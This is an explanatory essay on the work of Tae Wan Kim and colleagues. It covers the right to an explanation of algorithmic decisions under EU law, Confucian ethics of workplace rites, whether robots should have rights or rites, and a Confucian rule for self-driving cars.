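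A defender of the trust-based view can reply that counting these cases misses part of the benefit. A guarantee on a washing machine reassures buyers who never make a claim, and a company's readiness to explain could also reassure people who never ask. This reply addresses the claim that such cases are rare, but not the claim that something else would work better. If a good appeals process gave people the same assurance at lower cost, the case for a right to an explanation would be weak. To meet that objection, the argument needs the strong version of its second premise, which Kim and Routledge don't establish.

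Others think reliability is enough, since people reasonably take pills whose mechanism nobody understands if trials show them to be safe and effective. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) names Kim and Routledge as representatives of the trust-based view and replies that trust requires more than reliance. A trustworthy party must be competent and also respond to the interests of those who depend on it. Where fair procedure matters, as in hiring, good average results don't show that the process was fair. Cheon also corrects the trust-based view in two ways. Warranted trust is what matters morally, since an explanation that merely makes people feel confident may mislead them. The loan officers and doctors who use an algorithm also need explanations, because they can't take responsibility for their decisions without them.

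In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) propose instead that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct. This may be easier than explaining how the system reached the decision, and an applicant with a strong case could still use this standard to challenge a refusal. It would be less useful to someone who wants to know where her data went.

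The idea of incomplete consent has also appeared in law. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, argue that the opacity of automated lending leaves consent incomplete until an explanation is given after the decision. They also present evidence that the British public wants rejected credit applicants to have a right to such an explanation.

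### European law

When Kim and Routledge wrote, lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, contained a right to an explanation. The regulation requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Its clearest mention of explaining a decision after it has been made is in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but is not legally binding. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in a case about an automated credit check in Austria. It ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

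Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including employment and credit assessment. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision with the system's help.

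Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the general starting date in Article 113, but it may have little practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, did not change Article 86 but postponed until December 2, 2027 the rules that determine which of the listed systems count as high-risk. On one reading, a bank has no high-risk system until then and so owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the annex and does not depend on the postponed rules. Systems already in use by December 2027 may remain exempt afterward unless their design changes significantly.

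Article 86 is closest to Kim and Routledge's remedial right, but it is easier to invoke because people do not have to prove harm. It does not cover people who only supplied data and never received a decision.

### Kim on responsible AI in companies

Kim has also commented on company practice as a member of MIT Sloan Management Review's panel on responsible AI, the effort to build and use AI systems ethically. He voted on four statements. The votes are undated, but one of his answers mentions Google's then-recent firing of an AI ethics researcher, which suggests he voted in the early 2020s.

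Kim strongly agreed that mature responsible AI programs minimize system failures, because he thought a system that fails ethically is not successful, just as someone who harms others is not a great person. This reasoning makes the claim true more or less by definition, and leaves open whether companies with such programs have fewer failures.

Kim strongly disagreed that responsible AI constrains innovation, citing explainable AI as an example. US law requires lenders to give customers reasons for credit decisions, and Kim said such demands had pushed researchers to develop more transparent models. The example shows that ethical requirements can stimulate research, though they may still keep some products off the market.

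Kim disagreed that companies should tie responsible AI to corporate social responsibility (CSR), the voluntary good works that many firms publicize. "Much of CSR is strategy, but responsible AI is mandatory", he wrote. Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, gave to charity while it deceived people. He added that CSR programs depend on customers noticing them, but much responsible AI work is technical and hard to show them.

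Kim neither agreed nor disagreed that responsible AI belongs on top management's agenda. Senior managers influence how their employees behave, but he wanted more evidence that their involvement helps. He said it had turned out badly at Google because the company fired a member of its ethics team over a paper on the problems of large language models. He thought it was important to make internal ethics teams more independent.

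Kim and Routledge suggest that a trusted third party, such as the government, could hold a right to explanations on the public's behalf. They compare this to the role of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose approval gives patients some assurance about treatments they can't evaluate themselves.

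## Confucian ethics, from workplaces to robots

Kim's papers on value alignment take their principles from the Kantian tradition. Since at least 2012 he has also worked in Confucian ethics, which goes back to the Chinese philosopher Confucius (551–479 BCE). This tradition starts from relationships and holds that what people owe each other depends largely on their roles, such as parent, colleague or manager. Kim and Strudler applied this idea first to workplaces and about a decade later to robots.

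### Rites and role obligations

The Chinese word *li*, usually translated as "rite" or "ritual", brings to mind arranging vessels for a religious ceremony. Confucian texts extend it to everyday practices such as greetings, gifts and forms of speech.

The philosopher Herbert Fingarette used a handshake to explain the idea. When two acquaintances meet on the street, one smiles and holds out a hand, and the other does the same. They coordinate perfectly, though neither gives an order or pulls the other's hand up and down. Kim and Strudler define a rite as a series of related acts, usually by more than one person, through which the participants recognize the value of what they are doing together and take a stance toward each other. Role obligations are what each participant must do for the rite to succeed. Someone who ignores an outstretched hand has failed to meet such an obligation, although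 nobody has a right to a handshake.

In the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings, Confucius calls his student Zigong a jade vessel used in sacrifices. Such a vessel is sacred because of its part in the ceremony, regardless of its practical use. Kim and Strudler think people acquire a similar value by taking part in rites. They contrast this with a Western view that respecting people means not infringing their right to make reasonable choices.

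### Manners, rights and authority at work

In their first joint article, *Workplace Civility* (2012), Kim and Strudler ask why a morally decent workplace needs civility. Traditional moral theories have trouble with the question because a manager who never returns a greeting may do little measurable harm and violate no one's rights, yet the employees are not wrong to mind. Kim and Strudler answer that even in business, people may be sacred when they observe rituals that their culture has given ceremonial meaning. They conclude that organizations contain many morally important rituals, and that managers should protect the "intelligibility and integrity" of many of them. A farewell lunch, for example, loses its meaning if people go only because someone is taking attendance.

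This view of ritual explains well why small courtesies matter. It is less helpful with bad customs, such as always having the junior women pour the tea. If culture determines what a ritual expresses, those women need some other basis for objecting to the custom.

Rights are one such basis, but some scholars see them as foreign to Confucian ethics. In 2011, Strudler took part in a published exchange about the Confucian critique of rights in business. Kim (2014), in *Confucian Ethics and Labor Rights*, asked whether workers who hold Confucian ideals have any reason of their own to value rights at work. He took a "non-ideal" approach, asking what those ideals imply for the modern workplace as it is. He argues that workers could expect good treatment without demanding it if their managers were sages, the highest moral exemplars in Confucianism, but that ordinary managers offer no such guarantee.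 Kim concludes that even workers who regularly take part in workplace rites have a Confucian reason to value rights.

*Hierarchies and Dignity* (Kennedy, Kim and Strudler, 2016), a prize-winning article on workers' dignity, defends the chain of command on communitarian grounds, appealing to the good of a shared life. In its account, Confucian leaders earn authority by being competent and committed to creating value for everyone in the relationship, rather than through pedigree, and they lose it when they stop. Subordinates can then accept direction without losing dignity, because the hierarchy serves their good too.

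The difficulty is who decides whether a leader still meets that standard, because incompetent managers often think they are doing well. Kim's 2014 article suggests a remedy, since workers with rights don't have to wait for managers to notice their own failings.

### Why Kim and Strudler reject robot rights

Kim and Strudler's "Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?" appeared in June 2023 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. It opens with a video from the robot maker Boston Dynamics, in which employees kick Atlas, a six-foot humanoid robot, and hit it with a hockey stick. The video set off a debate about how people should treat robots.

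Kim and Strudler accept that robots could have moral status, meaning that how people treat them could matter morally, but deny that this means robots should have rights. Other writers often conflate the two. David Gunkel (2020), for example, asks when a robot might be due "some level of social standing or respect", then restates this as whether robots can and should have rights.

Kim and Strudler's main objection to rights is that rights are adversarial. Robots nearly always work alongside people, in nursing homes, factories or military units, but rights treat the two as separate parties whose claims may conflict. Kim and Strudler also think that talking about rights would change how people behave. Suppose a wife asks her husband to wash the dishes and he replies that he has a right not to. He could say the same to a stranger, so he is treating her like one. They add that studying economics,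 with its focus on self-interest, can make people less cooperative, and fear that thinking in terms of robots' rights could have a similar effect.

The dishes example shows that invoking a right can be hurtful, but having a right is different from invoking it. Spouses have a right not to be assaulted, even in happy couples who never mention it. Robots will also meet many people who are not on their team, such as pedestrians who share a sidewalk with a delivery robot.

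The philosopher Joel Feinberg argues that people can't do without rights. If Vik humiliates his colleague Matt for no reason, any bystander can say that Vik did wrong, but Matt has a special complaint because the wrong was done to him. Feinberg explains this as a violation of Matt's right. Kim and Strudler reply with an analogy from the philosopher Craig Ihara. When a basketball player fails to pass to an unguarded teammate under the basket, the whole team can complain, and the teammate doesn't say that she had a right to the ball.

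This shows that blame is possible without rights, but it does not explain Matt's special complaint, because a missed pass hurts all the players in much the same way, while humiliation hurts Matt in particular. Kim and Strudler's approach therefore works best where only a common goal is at stake.

### What a robot would do as a rites-bearer

Kim and Strudler imagine an engineer rehearsing with the robot Atlas for a disaster at a nuclear power plant. The engineer and Atlas share a goal, and each has obligations that follow from it. If the engineer recklessly endangers Atlas and puts the project at risk, he or she fails in a role obligation, whether or not Atlas has a right to safety.

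By the same reasoning, an engineer may kick Atlas to test its balance, since that helps the project, but kicking it for fun would corrupt the engineer's character. Kim and Strudler also ask what a good life for Atlas would be. They say that any answer, for now, has to depend on humans, and that being kicked in a test is probably consistent with Atlas's good life because it exists to extend human abilities. They are more demanding about a hypothetical AI-powered sex robot, arguing that neither its manufacturer's aim of profit nor its buyer's aim of pleasure fully determines what a good life for the robot would be.

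Kim and Strudler argue that robots can also be in charge, and give the example of an Amazon warehouse robot that directs workers as they move packages. If the robot is the more competent and committed participant, they say, it has authority and the workers should follow it. They add that workers should be encouraged to object if that authority becomes illegitimate, and that designers should build robots that can object to humans.

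The example is incomplete by the standard in "Hierarchies and Dignity", which requires authority to create value for everyone involved. Kim and Strudler mention only the warehouse's purpose, including its efficiency. Efficiency benefits Amazon and its customers, but workers may experience it mainly as a faster pace. Kim had considered this danger in "Master and slave", a 2021 article he co-wrote, which warns that people could drift into a slavish existence as AI takes over more productive work.

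### The abilities a robot would need

Kim and Strudler concede that the robots of 2023 could not take part in rites. A participant has to understand the social meaning of an interaction, respect others and have appropriate attitudes toward them. Whether a machine could ever do this depends partly on what a mind is.

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what behavior it leads to. On that view, a robot whose reasoning and behavior were similar enough to a person's could take part. Other philosophers believe functionalism leaves out consciousness, which they consider essential to human mental life. Kim and Strudler offer them a more tentative answer, based on Japanese attitudes to mountains. Many Japanese people regard mountains as sacred and want to preserve them for their own sake, although mountains are not conscious. People might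 give robots a similar status.

The mountain analogy only partly supports Kim and Strudler's argument. They define rites-bearers as agents who observe rites, which a mountain cannot do. People can revere a mountain, but it does not perform the rite, just as the jade vessel was part of the ceremony but did not perform it. The analogy shows that people can respect something that has no mind, but not whether such a thing can have obligations.

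Kim and Strudler also consider a figure from the *Analects*, the "village goody man", who appears virtuous but lacks the feelings that should accompany virtue. A critic could say that an unfeeling robot would be no better. Kim and Strudler answer that the man's fault is hypocrisy, and that robots need not pretend to have feelings. This defence would not cover many companion robots, whose makers design them to display affection.

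A robot would have to recognize when it is part of a team and what its role requires. In Carnegie Mellon University's 2023 press release *Robots and Rights*, Kim says that "a machine can learn that ability in various ways". The article is more specific, predicting that rites-bearing robots will have to wait for highly neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. This prediction, like the doubts about neural networks in the 2021 value alignment paper, looks too restrictive now that language models can identify people's roles and follow written rules. It is much less clear whether they have the attitudes that rites express.

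### Whose good the rites protect

Kim and Strudler expect readers to ask why anyone should respect robots at all. They answer that, to the extent that people make robots in their own image, "we degrade ourselves" by treating robots badly. They compare this to the religious idea that God cares about humans because He made them in His image, even though they resemble Him only slightly.

This claim could be a prediction that people who abuse humanlike robots become crueler to each other. Psychologists would have to test that, and the article offers no evidence on it. The claim could also be that abusing a humanlike thing is degrading in itself, just as it is degrading to spit on a photograph of one's mother even if nobody finds out. This second reading doesn't depend on a prediction, but it makes the respect owed to robots depend on how closely they resemble people. A company could then escape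 the obligation by making its robots look and behave less like people.

On either version, the reason not to abuse the robot is what the abuse does to humans. Kant similarly defended kindness to animals by arguing that cruelty to them damages a person's character. In the rest of the article, Kim and Strudler go further, saying that a team's goal must include a flourishing life for both human and robot. But this adds little protection if a robot's good depends entirely on human purposes, as they say it does for now. Under their proposal, today's robots have a place in human practices, but only a future robot with a good of its own would have standing for its own sake.

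The strongest objection to treating a robot as a participant in rites would not apply to a conscious one. But if the robot could also suffer, the case for denying it rights would be much weaker than it is for Atlas. Saying that someone who tortured it had let the team down or degraded himself would leave out the main wrong, which would be to the robot itself. The robot would have the same special complaint against its torturer that Matt has against Vik.

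Role obligations could also justify servitude. If a robot's purpose partly determines what is good for it, a manufacturer could build a robot to serve and then say that serving is its good life. Kim and Strudler partly guard against this, because they don't let manufacturers or buyers fully define a robot's good and they want robots to be able to object. However, a robot that can object but can't refuse still depends on its owner's goodwill.

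Kim's own work on labor contains the best reply. In 2014 he argued that Confucian workers have reason to value rights because their managers are not sages, and robot owners are not sages either. Kim could answer that today's robots have no interests for rights to protect, which is plausible, but that answer would fail for robots advanced enough to participate fully in rites. The 2023 article says that people should fall back on individual rights where relationships are not like those of a team or family, but it does not explain why a mistreated robot should be denied that fallback.

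The article seems to have attracted more press coverage than detailed criticism. Downes, who writes a blog on learning and technology, welcomed its challenge to the assumption that sentience or personhood automatically brings rights. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk had already taken a more hostile view in 2020, arguing that robots are not the kind of thing that could be granted rights and calling in their paper's title for talk about human welfare instead (barnoldlaw, 2025, *Robot Rights?*, a law blog post). They would agree with Kim and Strudler's refusal of rights, but probably not with the idea that a robot could be a partner with a good life of its own.

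### A Confucian algorithm for self-driving cars

Confucian ethics can also guide a machine's choices without determining what we owe the machine. In *A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Sui and Grève use it to decide whom a self-driving car should protect when every option will hurt someone. They surveyed two groups of 200 people in China. One group said whether they would divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five. The other said whether they would buy a car that would kill one person to save five.

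| Person who would die | Would divert the trolley | Would buy the car |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 66.5% | 58% |
| The respondent | 54% | 42% |
| A member of the respondent's family | 33.5% | 37% |

People were least willing to sacrifice a relative, though in the car group the difference between a relative and oneself was only ten people out of 200. Sui and Grève want to avoid a rule that people accept in theory but reject in practice. They draw their moral justification for partiality from Confucianism, not from the survey. The Confucian philosopher Mencius thought it natural to love a brother's child more than a neighbor's, and wanted people to extend such love from their family to the rest of society. Sui and Grève therefore propose that cars could give selected people extra protection, through either each user's own settings or settings that are mandatory for everyone.

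Their proposal has a limit that Kim and Strudler acknowledge in their own. Kim and Strudler say that Confucian roles no longer suffice between strangers and that individual rights should apply instead. A pedestrian in front of the car is usually a stranger to the family inside, and can reasonably ask why a parent's love for a child in the back seat should expose anyone outside the car to more danger.
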